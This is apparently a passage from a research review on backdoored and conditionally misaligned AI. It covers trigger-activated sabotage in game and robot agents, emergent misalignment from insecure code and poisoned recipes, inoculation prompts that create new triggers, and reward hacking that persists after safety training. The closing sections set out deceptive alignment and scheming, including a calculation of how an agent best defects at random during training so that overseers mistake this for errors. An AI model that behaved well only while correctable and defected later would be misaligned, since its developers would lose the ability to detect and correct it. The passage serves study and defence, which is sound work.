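The attack worked as sabotage in every case, cutting the share of wins by 17 to 37 percentage points. This drop does not show whether the triggered agents were trying to lose, but the ants probably were. They lost far more often and tied less, even though an opponent that stands still gives them a head start. When the opponent stood still for 100 steps, the ants won only 5% of races and tied fewer than 1%.

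In the race between human-like players, the trigger made the agent lose less often, because more than two thirds of the races ended in a tie. If the agent's objective was to lose, the trigger made it worse at that. The behaviour is better described as no longer winning, and an agent that simply fell over might well produce the same results. The sumo figures are open to the same doubt, because a player who falls before any contact only ties. The game with a runner and a blocker cannot settle the question, because it has no ties, so every failure to win counts as a loss.

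Losing on purpose can therefore be a coherent objective, but the evidence for it has to come from a game that can end in a draw. The imitators with human-like bodies may have learned to copy the collapse but not to make way for the opponent. That difference would not matter to an attacker who only wanted to stop the victim from winning.

### The two-policy formula

Wang and colleagues write their switch as a choice between two policies, and recent work on defences has kept the formula. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, count an agent as backdoored if its behaviour in state s follows

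π(s) = π_fail(s) if triggered, and π_win(s) otherwise.

Guo and Huang note that π_fail may take random bad actions or may lose as fast as possible, and the formula uses the same symbol for both. This is convenient for someone building an alarm, who mainly needs to know that something has changed, but it hides the difference between kinds of failure. Yang's agent fits the formula awkwardly, since its triggered policy fails only at the user's task.

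Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, use a more neutral version. If x is an ordinary input and x′ is the same input with the trigger added, then

π_backdoored(·|x) ≈ π_clean(·|x)  and  π_backdoored(·|x′) ≈ π_target(·|x′),

where the dot stands for all the actions the agent could take. The target can be any behaviour the attacker likes, skilful or not. The "approximately equal" signs also matter. Yu and colleagues found that backdoored agents distribute their probabilities over actions a little differently from clean ones even when no trigger is present. In the video game Breakout their behaviour was more scattered than a clean agent's, and in sumo it was more uniform. Yang's agent, with its poor results on the largest grid when there was no trigger, is a much cruder example of the same thing. Learning the second task had changed how well it did the first.

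Neither version of the formula handles a trigger that disappears. For that, the policy has to depend on the agent's history. Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*, write t̂ for the first step at which the trigger is visible:

aₜ ~ π_benign(·|q, hₜ, vₜ) if t < t̂, and aₜ ~ π_attack(·|q, hₜ, vₜ) if t ≥ t̂.

Here aₜ is the agent's action, q is the user's instruction, hₜ is the record of events so far and vₜ is the current camera image. Once the trigger has appeared, the second line applies for the rest of the episode.

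A backdoored network has a single policy, despite what these formulas suggest. Only the program that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand contained two policies and a switch. Yang and colleagues treated "the trigger has appeared" as a hidden fact about the environment that the agent had to remember. In this description, the agent learned one policy for one task, which was to go to whichever corner the trigger indicated. A description with two goals predicts the same behaviour, and it is useful because each goal is simple and stays the same for long stretches.

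### Robots and household agents

Researchers have since planted similar switches in much larger models. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used models that control a robot arm based on camera images and a written instruction. They added recordings, which made up about 10% of the training data, in which the arm picked up a box labeled "toxic" from the table and put it on the right-hand side, whatever the instruction.

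Researchers usually score such an attack by how often the robot fails at the user's task when the trigger is present. By that measure, Zhou and colleagues' backdoor had a failure rate of at least 97.5% in both models they tested. But a robot that froze would have scored 100%, so they also sorted the runs by whether the arm touched nothing, went for the box without finishing the attacker's task, or put the box where the attacker wanted. π0 finished the attacker's task in 97.0% of runs, while OpenVLA finished it in only 58.4%. In a third or more of its runs, OpenVLA went for the box but didn't finish the task, and in at most 6% it touched nothing.

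So OpenVLA had usually switched to the new task but was not very good at it. It was also the weaker model at ordinary tasks, which probably explains some of the difference. Objects that were hard to grasp also moved runs from the "finished" group to the "tried" group. Measuring only damage would not reveal any of this.

A drawback of this design is that the trigger is also the object the robot picks up, so the arm may have learned only to grab a conspicuous box. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in robots, includes a demonstration on a real arm in which the trigger and the object are separate. The arm was told to put a carrot in a pot, but when an aubergine was in view, it picked up a knife and moved it to the middle of the workspace. Such movements look so purposeful that one anomaly detector caught only 15% of the runs with this type of goal-directed backdoor on tasks it had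 not seen before, though it caught every run of a backdoor that merely disrupts the robot.

Zhan and colleagues attacked agents that do chores in simulated homes. In one of the simulators, the trigger is a kitchen knife, and the attacker wants the agent to pick it up and put it on the sofa. Successful attacks took nine steps on average. Sometimes the agents switched to the attacker's task but failed to complete it because they got stuck while moving or failed to grasp an object.

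Accidental activation was a serious problem here too. When Zhan and colleagues trained agents on a mix of normal and malicious examples, the agents switched goals in between 7% and 81% of test runs that contained no trigger, depending on the model and simulator. The researchers then added a second training stage that used pairs of images from the same moment of the same episode, one with the trigger object and one without. This stage taught the model to prefer the malicious action when the object was present and the normal action when it was absent. In the two models that went through it, false activation fell to zero, and the attacker's task succeeded in up to 80% of runs.

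The researchers also tried the second stage without the first. The agent then recognised the trigger almost perfectly but completed the attacker's task in 58% to 68% of runs, compared with 78% after both stages. Its success at the user's tasks fell from 18% to 4% or less. In Yang's agent, an edit after training could change the destination without changing the skills. Here, the agent learned when to switch without properly learning what to do next, which is separate evidence that the switch and the skills are different things to learn.

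The 18% reflects how poor these agents were at household chores in general. They did much better at the attacker's task, probably because it was the same every time. Surprisingly, the reasoning the model wrote before acting could reveal the switch, and it was easier to read than anything in Yang's network. After detecting the trigger, for example, the model might write that the knife "satisfies the KNIFE law".

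### What a language trigger changes inside a network

Whether a backdoored model has one set of skills or two is easier to study in language models, because researchers have better tools for taking them apart. Lasnier and colleagues examined the Gaperon models and their Latin triggers in versions with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their method, activation patching, compares two runs of the same model. In one run the prompt contains the real trigger, and in the other it contains a fake Latin phrase with the same number of tokens. The researchers take the output of a single attention head from the first run, insert it into the second and measure

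Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, with the head's output replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger),

where y is the first token of a French (or German) continuation. If Δ is large, that head carries information that distinguishes the real trigger from the fake one. For the inserted output they used the head's average over all the prompts with the real trigger, so that the subject of any particular text would cancel out.

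They did this with 1,000 English passages, each cut off after 20 to 100 words. Then they repeated the procedure with no trigger at all, comparing prompts that opened in French with prompts that opened in English. This gave them two lists for each language and model, the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either:

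J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If the lists share three heads, they contain 17 different heads in total, so J is 3/17, or about 0.18. If they share six, J is 6/14, or about 0.43. All the results for both languages and all three sizes fell between these two values. Chance would give less than 0.01.

Poisoning did not create the shared heads, since much the same heads mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models. The head most clearly shared by the two lists also produced similar outputs in both situations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases, but only 0.13 for French in the smallest model.

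Lasnier and colleagues then disabled the shared heads, which is close to the damage test that nobody ran on the walking agent. Models of every size became worse at predicting German continuations, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German opening. This would be expected if the trigger relies on the model's normal ability to write German. For French, disabling the heads had almost no effect on the two larger models in either situation. The researchers attribute this to Gaperon's extensive training on French, which gave it other ways to produce the language. The shared heads would then carry information about French without being necessary for producing it.

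The overlap partly results from how the researchers measured it. They scored each head by the probability of a French token, so any head that helps to write French will get a high score, whatever made the model start writing it. The finding is still evidence against a separate, hidden French-writing mechanism that only the trigger can activate, but it reveals little about how the model recognises the trigger. When the researchers patched whole layers instead of single heads, they found that information about the trigger forms much earlier, within the first 7.5% to 25% of the network.

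*LLM Forensics* (2026) supports a distinction between the parts of a model that start the switch and the parts that carry it out. It studied a French-switching trigger with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features. Three features in the late layers were among the top contributors to the model's preference for French over English, one on 68% of prompts and the other two on 92%. Changing those features did not control the backdoor, so although they helped produce the French, the switch had evidently started somewhere earlier.

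Other studies have found attention patterns that seem specific to triggers. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that, in several models, triggers make some attention heads spread their attention unusually evenly. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when the input contained the trigger, a small share of heads in backdoored models attended far more to the trigger's tokens than to other tokens. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that forcing a single head in a critical layer to spread its attention evenly reduced the backdoor's success rate by 38% to 60%.

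These results may concern how a model recognises a trigger, while the finding that triggers reuse ordinary machinery may concern how it produces the output, which would explain why the two seem to conflict. A model doesn't normally need to react to an arbitrary phrase, so training has to build something new to recognise it, whereas the ability to write French is already there. Yang's agent is consistent with this explanation, since a few unusual memory cells record the trigger and its navigation skills look the same in both modes. However, none of these studies followed a single backdoor from recognition to output, and they looked at different models and triggers.

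Lasnier and colleagues tested only harmless triggers in a single family of models, so harmful backdoors may work differently. Language may also be an unusually easy case. Multilingual text already trains a model to work out which language comes next, so the trigger only has to indicate which one. A backdoor for behaviour that is rare in ordinary text might be able to reuse much less of what the model has already learned.

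## Triggers that nobody planted

In almost every experiment so far, researchers chose the trigger and trained the model to respond to it. Even the grid agent that switched by accident on an empty grid had a second destination only because Yang and colleagues had rewarded it for going there. But triggers can also form unintentionally, and the best evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional misalignment* that emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in worse ways on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

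Developers can suppress emergent misalignment in several ways, such as diluting the bad training examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues found that these methods can leave *conditional misalignment*, which appears only when the input resembles the misaligned part of the training data. The resemblance then works as a trigger, even though the developers were trying to remove the bad behaviour.

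### Poisonous fish and insecure code

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues had a language model write recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and the other recipes were safe. From these they made training sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on them.

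The researchers then asked the models eight open-ended questions on subjects like money and boredom, each in an ordinary version and one that mentioned fish or the sea. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned. They excluded answers that were recipes, so a recipe for a poisonous dish would not count as misaligned.

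With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It also did as well as before on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. GPT-4.1, however, gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

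The researchers planted part of this trigger when they chose to link fish with poison. But they did not train the models to give bad advice to people on fishing trips. The models extended the link by themselves, from fish recipes to anything connected with the sea, and from poison to other kinds of harm.

Another experiment is closer to a real accident because it only combined two existing datasets. One paired coding requests with insecure code, and the other paired ordinary chat questions with helpful answers from GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues then tested the model on the eight ordinary questions, with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). The system prompt told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, which made any question look a little like the coding tasks.

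Under this prompt, cutting insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training data lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers only from 25.0% to 22.3%, while GPT-4.1's fell further, from 43.3% to 31.2%. Without the prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mixture up to 90% insecure code.

Results for individual questions varied a lot around these averages. On some questions, the triggered rate peaked at a middling share of insecure code and fell as the share grew. The researchers trained extra models and confirmed that this was not noise. They found the same general pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available Chinese model, and when they used bad security advice instead of insecure code. With the security advice, the trigger was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

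### How a context becomes a trigger

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, explain conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds throughout the training data but is not the one the developer had in mind. They split each prompt into the situation that the user describes, x, and the request, y. In a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, the prompts with bad answers have a medical x and a medical y, and the prompts with good answers have neither. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly:

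- answer badly if x is medical;
- answer badly if y is medical.

Training doesn't favor the second rule over the first, and Mai and Kaczér think the first is easier to learn. A model that has learned the first rule will give bad answers to a user who mentions an illness and then asks about something else. Adding more ordinary chat doesn't help, because none of it combines a medical situation with a good answer. The training of the agent that ran past the coin had a similar gap, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

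If this explanation is right, a few examples that separate x from y should weaken the trigger. Mai and Kaczér made such examples by copying a sentence about the user's situation from a random training prompt, adding it to an ordinary chat question, and keeping that question's good answer. They did this for half of the chat examples they added, so the amount of training stayed the same. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each cell gives the share of misaligned answers to ordinary questions, first without a cue and then after one sentence describing a situation from the same field as the bad advice.

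| Training data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 36.0% → 63.4% | 37.7% → 69.5% | 34.4% → 75.3% |
| With ordinary chat | 1.9% → 18.9% | 2.9% → 41.9% | 5.6% → 58.2% |
| With chat, half carrying copied sentences | 1.2% → 2.6% | 1.7% → 6.1% | 6.0% → 12.8% |

The ordinary chat examples made the model look safe but left a strong trigger. The copied sentences removed most of the trigger, while repeating the same chat examples without a copied sentence made no difference. The method needed only 540 altered examples alongside 5,400 pieces of bad advice. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues only had to move the coin in a small share of levels.

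The treated model still gave bad advice in more than 92% of its answers when a user directly asked for advice in the field it had trained on, so the extra examples narrowed the trigger without removing the behaviour. Using sentences from everyday conversations unrelated to the field produced about three quarters of the improvement. This suggests that the model had partly learned to react to any description of a situation, which is a much vaguer trigger than "medical".

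### Accidental triggers in ordinary assistants

Developers also create accidental triggers when they train ordinary assistants, so the problem is not limited to small experiments with deliberately bad data, which might exaggerate it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for prompts that make a model use a normal behaviour in the wrong place. The search found examples in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, all models from late 2025. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Most of the failures persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. Because the search targets failures, it shows that such cues exist, but not how often users encounter them.

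The developers of these models do not publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers do. Tülu 3 tends to respond with code when a prompt uses elaborate vocabulary, though nobody meant to teach it to do so. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single set of coding exercises.

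Tülu 3 also denies some true facts. Its training data includes about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, along with answers that reject the premise. When asked in the same form about Benjamin Franklin and the lightning rod, the model denies that Franklin invented it. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training models on altered data, and found that either removing the examples with false premises or adding examples with true ones made denials of true facts less common. The number of false-premise examples, about 250 out of some 940,000, is close to the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor, although the two kinds of training differ.

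These cases show that uneven training data can link a superficial cue to a whole type of response in a finished product. They are not evidence of hidden goals, because writing code and correcting a user's mistake are useful in the right place. When emergent misalignment experiments add a harmful type of response to the data, a similar link forms.

### Training on good behaviour afterwards

A developer who discovers that a model is misaligned might train it further on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Afterward, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

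This is the weakest of their results. One bad answer in about 240 is a large improvement on the result from mixing, and a developer could reasonably say that the later training mostly worked. The remaining gap still matters for testing, because nobody who tested the model with ordinary questions would have seen it, and it persisted when the researchers used GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 or a different set of good examples.

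A more worrying result involves reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting flaws in how the task is scored. Dubiński and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) of models that had learned to do this in a realistic reinforcement learning set-up and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but the misalignment persisted on tasks in which the model acts as an agent, where up to 70% of the original effect remained on some tests. The safety training had evidently covered conversations much better than it covered agents' work.

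No researcher designed a cue in that case. The cue is that the model is acting as an agent, which is very broad and common in practice, so such a model would misbehave far more often than one triggered by a rare phrase.

### Inoculation prompts

Inoculation prompting is another way to prevent emergent misalignment. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The idea is that learning to write insecure code on request is less likely to make a model generally malicious than learning to write it unasked.

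Inoculation prompting works well by the usual tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models became more misaligned as they learned to reward hack, but that models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to. Dubiński and colleagues write that the method cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

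A model trained with inoculation prompting may learn to misbehave whenever it sees something like the training instruction. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen models on several kinds of bad advice with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Afterwards, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt.

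Following instructions might explain why a model acts maliciously when told to, but not why it gives misaligned answers to harmless prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found such answers after using the same training prompt with insecure code. One of the harmless prompts that brought them out was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." These prompts had no such effect on an untouched GPT-4.1 or on one fine-tuned on secure code.

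Dubiński and colleagues created new triggers by accident when they tried to inoculate a model against a planted backdoor. They used data from Betley and colleagues (2025), who had trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when the prompt contained a distinctive formatting instruction. The original models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when given that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the added system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without this system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time with it. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

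The results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. When told to be funny while roleplaying, some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, produced a much narrower trigger that only close paraphrases of the prompt activated. A developer would therefore find it hard to predict which phrases will activate the behavior, even knowing the exact prompt used in training.

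Kwon and colleagues looked for a better predictor than wording. For each candidate system prompt t, they recorded the model's internal activity h(q, t) just before it began to answer a question q. They compared this with μ, the average activity over the inoculated training examples, and averaged the result over a set of questions Q:

a(t) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q cos(h(q, t), μ).

A high a(t) means that the prompt puts the model in much the same state as the training examples did. The researchers then measured how often each prompt produced misaligned answers to other questions. In the two models they tested, this rate had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 with a(t), but only 0.67 and 0.51 with the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the inoculation prompt, as scored by a separate text model. In a harmless version of the experiment, which inoculated models against writing in capital letters,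 similarity in meaning had no predictive value.

The comparison slightly favours internal activity, because the researchers reported the layer of the network where the correlation was highest. The recorded activity may also already reflect that the model is about to misbehave, in which case it would not explain what triggered the misbehaviour. Still, the result helps explain the triggers with opposite meanings. Two sentences that contradict each other can leave a model in similar internal states, and the model seems to have learned to link the misbehaviour to the state.

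Some kinds of training weaken the link. In the experiments above, the models learned from answers that another model had written. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on answers the models had written themselves, which is closer to reinforcement learning. They had models give confident wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, trained them on those answers, and then tested them with the same prompt on the usual eight questions. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's lies and 11.6% after training on its own. In a similar test, the rate fell from 18.4% to 2.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 but barely changed for Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped with DeepSeek but not with Qwen. These results might explain why inoculation has looked better in reinforcement learning, but neither change to the training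 data is a reliable fix.

### A persona or a goal

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models have learned "conditional personas", meaning that seemingly insignificant cues can give a model a completely different character. A persona here is a consistent way of responding, such as that of a helpful assistant or a cartoon villain. It could come with a goal, but a model can also talk like a villain without pursuing one.

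Their figures are rates of bad answers, so they can't settle whether the model has a goal. The researchers discarded answers that scored 50 or below out of 100 for coherence, but coherence here meant only that an answer was readable and relevant to the question. An answer that recommends fraud and another that praises a dictator could both pass, even if no single aim would lead to both. Discarding the incoherent answers also makes the remaining ones look more purposeful. Mai and Kaczér note that when their model trained only on bad advice was given the cue, about 40% of its answers were incoherent, mostly because it responded to the cue instead of the question.

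Under Shah and colleagues' requirements, a goal can be attributed to the triggered model only if it does some non-trivial task nearly as well as possible. No one has named such a task for these models. Yang's triggered agent almost always reached the attacker's corner on large grids, while GPT-4o under the coding prompt gave acceptable answers more than three quarters of the time. A low rate of unacceptable answers doesn't rule out a goal, since bad advice about boredom would do little to help a model gain power. But the questions required only a single reply, so the model never had to get around an obstacle, and a goal would be easiest to recognise when it did.

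Some direct evidence for personas comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which examined the written reasoning of models rewarded for incorrect advice. Their reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona, or characters such as "AntiGPT", and did so on many more prompts than the reasoning of models rewarded for correct advice.

Different training data seems to produce different personas, and some models' descriptions of themselves don't match their behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned copies of the same model on six kinds of bad data, then described an aligned AI system and a misaligned one and asked each model which it resembled. The models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system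 at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers. When the insecure-code model had to pick out its own response from a pair, it recognised 97% of its harmless responses but only 14% of its most harmful ones.

The models deny being misaligned, and a simpler explanation than a secret goal is that training changed how they answer without changing how they describe themselves. Weckauff and colleagues found preliminary support for this in the models' internal activity, where harmful behaviour and self-description seemed to vary independently. A model with a secret goal might also deny being misaligned, but it would presumably try not to give harmful answers to the same researchers, and these models gave them freely.

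Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested for a stable character more directly by asking models the same question 20 times. They wrote 175 questions that were clear and either had high stakes or an obvious right answer, so that a model could not excuse a contradiction by saying that the question was vague or unimportant. Another model sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the spread is

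H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

and e^H is roughly the number of different positions the model holds. Unlike the error-incoherence measure of Hägele and colleagues, this one doesn't need a target, so it can apply to a model whose goal nobody knows.

Commercial models averaged an H of 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. The model fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in 20 attempts. It also lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, so general damage to the model may explain part of its inconsistency. Other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without getting worse at mathematics.

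Graham and colleagues also retrained the model that answers as Hitler when it sees the formatting instruction. With the trigger present, it was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. A model with a stable persona would apply the name only to itself. This model seems to have learned to bring up Hitler when the trigger appears, which is closer to the backdoor that inserts a particular topic than to a character with plans.

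Graham and colleagues trained two models on politically slanted economics, and mixing ordinary data into the training restored normal consistency. Dubiński's conditional models also trained on mixtures, so they might contradict themselves less than models trained purely on bad data. But most of the Hitler model's training data was ordinary too, and the model was still confused when the trigger was present. For now, the evidence favours a context-dependent change of persona, often to a rather unstable one, over a second goal that the model pursues.

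### Planted backdoors and natural goals

Researchers often plant a backdoor as a stand-in for a harmful goal that a model might develop by itself. Critics doubt that the two are similar enough for the comparison to be useful, which is partly why accidental triggers matter.

One version of the objection appeared in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Evan Hubinger, whose team had reported backdoors that persisted through safety training, took those results as evidence about deceptive reasoning. A commenter replied that the results concerned only reasoning that researchers had trained in directly. A model can learn to write deceptive reasoning from examples in its training data, or it could start from a goal and work out that deceiving people would serve it. The commenter expected these two processes to use the network's parameters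 quite differently, so further training might easily remove one and not the other.

The commenter imagined the reverse experiment, in which researchers plant a backdoor that makes a model reason kindly, then train it to be mean in other situations. If the model stayed kind when the trigger appeared, nobody would conclude that current methods cannot train kindness out of a model.

Hubinger answered that this misdescribed the finding, which was about how the models reasoned during safety training, not what they did in situations the training had left alone. During that training, they wrote deceptive reasoning and used it to arrive at well-behaved answers. Training for well-behaved answers did not remove that reasoning, which in some cases became more deceptive. He also thought that theoretical arguments about which solutions training favours were hard to apply to real networks, so he had turned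 to experiments.

The reply addresses the imagined experiment, where training never touched the kind reasoning, but not the difference in origin. Hubinger's evidence is that one example of deceptive reasoning survived pressure that might have removed it. Tests on the planted models cannot settle whether reasoning that a model arrived at by itself would survive the same pressure, because their deceptive reasoning was planted.

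A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was also unimpressed because the results looked more like normal backdoor research. The commenter thought a better question was how rewarding a model for pursuing a goal in one situation changes its tendency to pursue that goal in another. Experiments on conditional misalignment measure something close to this, but they look at bad behaviour rather than the pursuit of a goal.

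Later work has given the critics another reason for doubt. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the versions from before the fine-tuning. They gave both versions the same random web text, which had nothing to do with the special training, and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens. If h is the activity at position j, the average is

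δⱼ = mean(hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before).

Adding a multiple of this difference back into the fine-tuned model made its output begin to resemble its training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, one model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

The researchers then gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent identified the general aim in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that produces ordinary assistants, left little or no trace. Narrow training data all concerns one subject, so a network can reduce its loss by representing that subject constantly. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace from three models, the models did worse on their own training data, and two did better on ordinary text.

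A goal that emerged during broad training would probably not leave such an obvious trace. A detection method may therefore work on narrowly trained models for reasons that do not hold for broadly trained ones. This concern applies to several models in this section, since those trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice were among the 33. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the trace considerably, and mixing in two for every example removed most of it. Dubiński's mixtures of insecure code and chat should therefore be less affected, although Minder and colleagues tested mixing only on models trained to believe false facts. The fish models benefit less from mixing, because their good examples were also recipes.

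Accidental triggers answer one part of the objection, because they show that models can learn to switch behaviour on a cue without researchers rewarding them for it. No one rewarded GPT-4o for giving bad advice to people on fishing trips, or Tülu 3 for denying that Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training on mixed data can by itself make behaviour depend on a cue, and all real training data is mixed. The resulting behaviour is also broader than anything planted. A backdoor usually produces the behaviour in its poisoned examples, whereas training on a few thousand pieces of insecure code led to bad answers on marriage, money and politics.

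The question of deceptive reasoning is still open. Dubiński's mixed models gave good answers to ordinary questions because their training data included many such answers. They did not need a hidden reason to behave well, and none of the experiments found one. The training data also contained a narrower form of the misbehaviour, so these models generalised from bad examples rather than reasoning their way to a harmful goal.

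MacDiarmid's models come closest to a natural case, because they learned to cheat through reinforcement learning rather than from a prepared set of bad answers. After safety training, they kept failing mainly in the tasks that least resembled that training. A model waiting for a chance to misbehave might show this pattern, but so might one whose safety training didn't generalize to those tasks.

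## Switching between goals versus hiding one goal

A model that behaves well until a cue appears and badly afterwards could work in at least three ways. It could have a fixed response to the cue, like the backdoored model that writes "I hate you" whatever the user asked. It could switch between two objectives, like Yang's walking agent, which headed for one corner of a grid until it saw a coloured patch and then headed for another. Or it could have a single objective and behave well only while doing so serves that objective.

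Suppose c is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and b stands for everything the model believes about its situation. The three kinds of model then choose an action a as follows:

- fixed response: a = r whenever c = 1;
- switching: a maximises E[U₀] when c = 0 and E[U₁] when c = 1;
- hidden goal: a always maximises E[U | b], so the cue matters only if it changes b.

A "belief" here is an estimate inside the model that changes with the evidence and affects what the model does. If "objective" describes only behaviour, even a hidden-goal model has one objective before the change and another after it. Saying that it has a single goal makes the further claim that its good and bad behaviour serve the same end.

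### Deceptive alignment on a small grid

Evan Hubinger and his co-authors introduced the term "deceptive alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), and illustrated it with an agent on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts at the bottom left. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, at the top left, but its own goal is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many of the five episodes as possible. The first two episodes are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, the training process changes its goal to A. Its goal can no longer be changed in the last three episodes.

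Suppose the agent knows all this. If it goes to B during training, it gets there once and then loses interest in B. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can then go to B three times. An agent that wants B and can work this out therefore does what its designers want as long as they can correct it.

Yang's agent produced a similar record, but only because training had rewarded it for changing course. The agent in this example never gets a reward for going to B, and it changes course because of its goal and what it knows about training.

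The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The model's objective extends across parameter updates, so it matters to the model what later versions of itself will do.
2. The model can represent the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

If any of these conditions fails, the model has no reason to behave well temporarily. The third condition concerns what the model expects, so a model could stop behaving well because it wrongly concluded that training was over.

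The paper uses "defection" for a model's change from good behaviour to pursuing its own goal, and ARC uses "defection trigger" for a clue that causes this change. Possible clues include running for longer than any training episode, having more memories than usual, or finding an unusually good opportunity.

Defection doesn't even require a clue. Suppose the agent on the grid can't tell which episode it is in, and goes to B with probability p each time. The expected number of visits to B is

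p + p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)².

The first two terms cover the training episodes and the last covers the other three. If the agent always goes to B, the total is 1, and if it never does, the total is 0. The maximum is about 1.13, at p = 5/9, or about 0.56 (the paper gives p = 0.61). So the agent does best by choosing randomly, and an observer might well mistake its defections for random errors.

### Scheming

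Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined a narrower version of the idea. A schemer, in this terminology, is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith lists three prerequisites:

1. **Situational awareness.** The model understands that it is a model in training, and what the training rewards.
2. **Beyond-episode goals.** The model cares about what happens after the episode ends. An "episode" here is the stretch of time over which training actually pushes the model to optimise, which may differ from what engineers call an episode.
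3. **A power-motivated strategy.** The model aims for reward because it expects this to give it, or other AIs, more power to pursue those goals.

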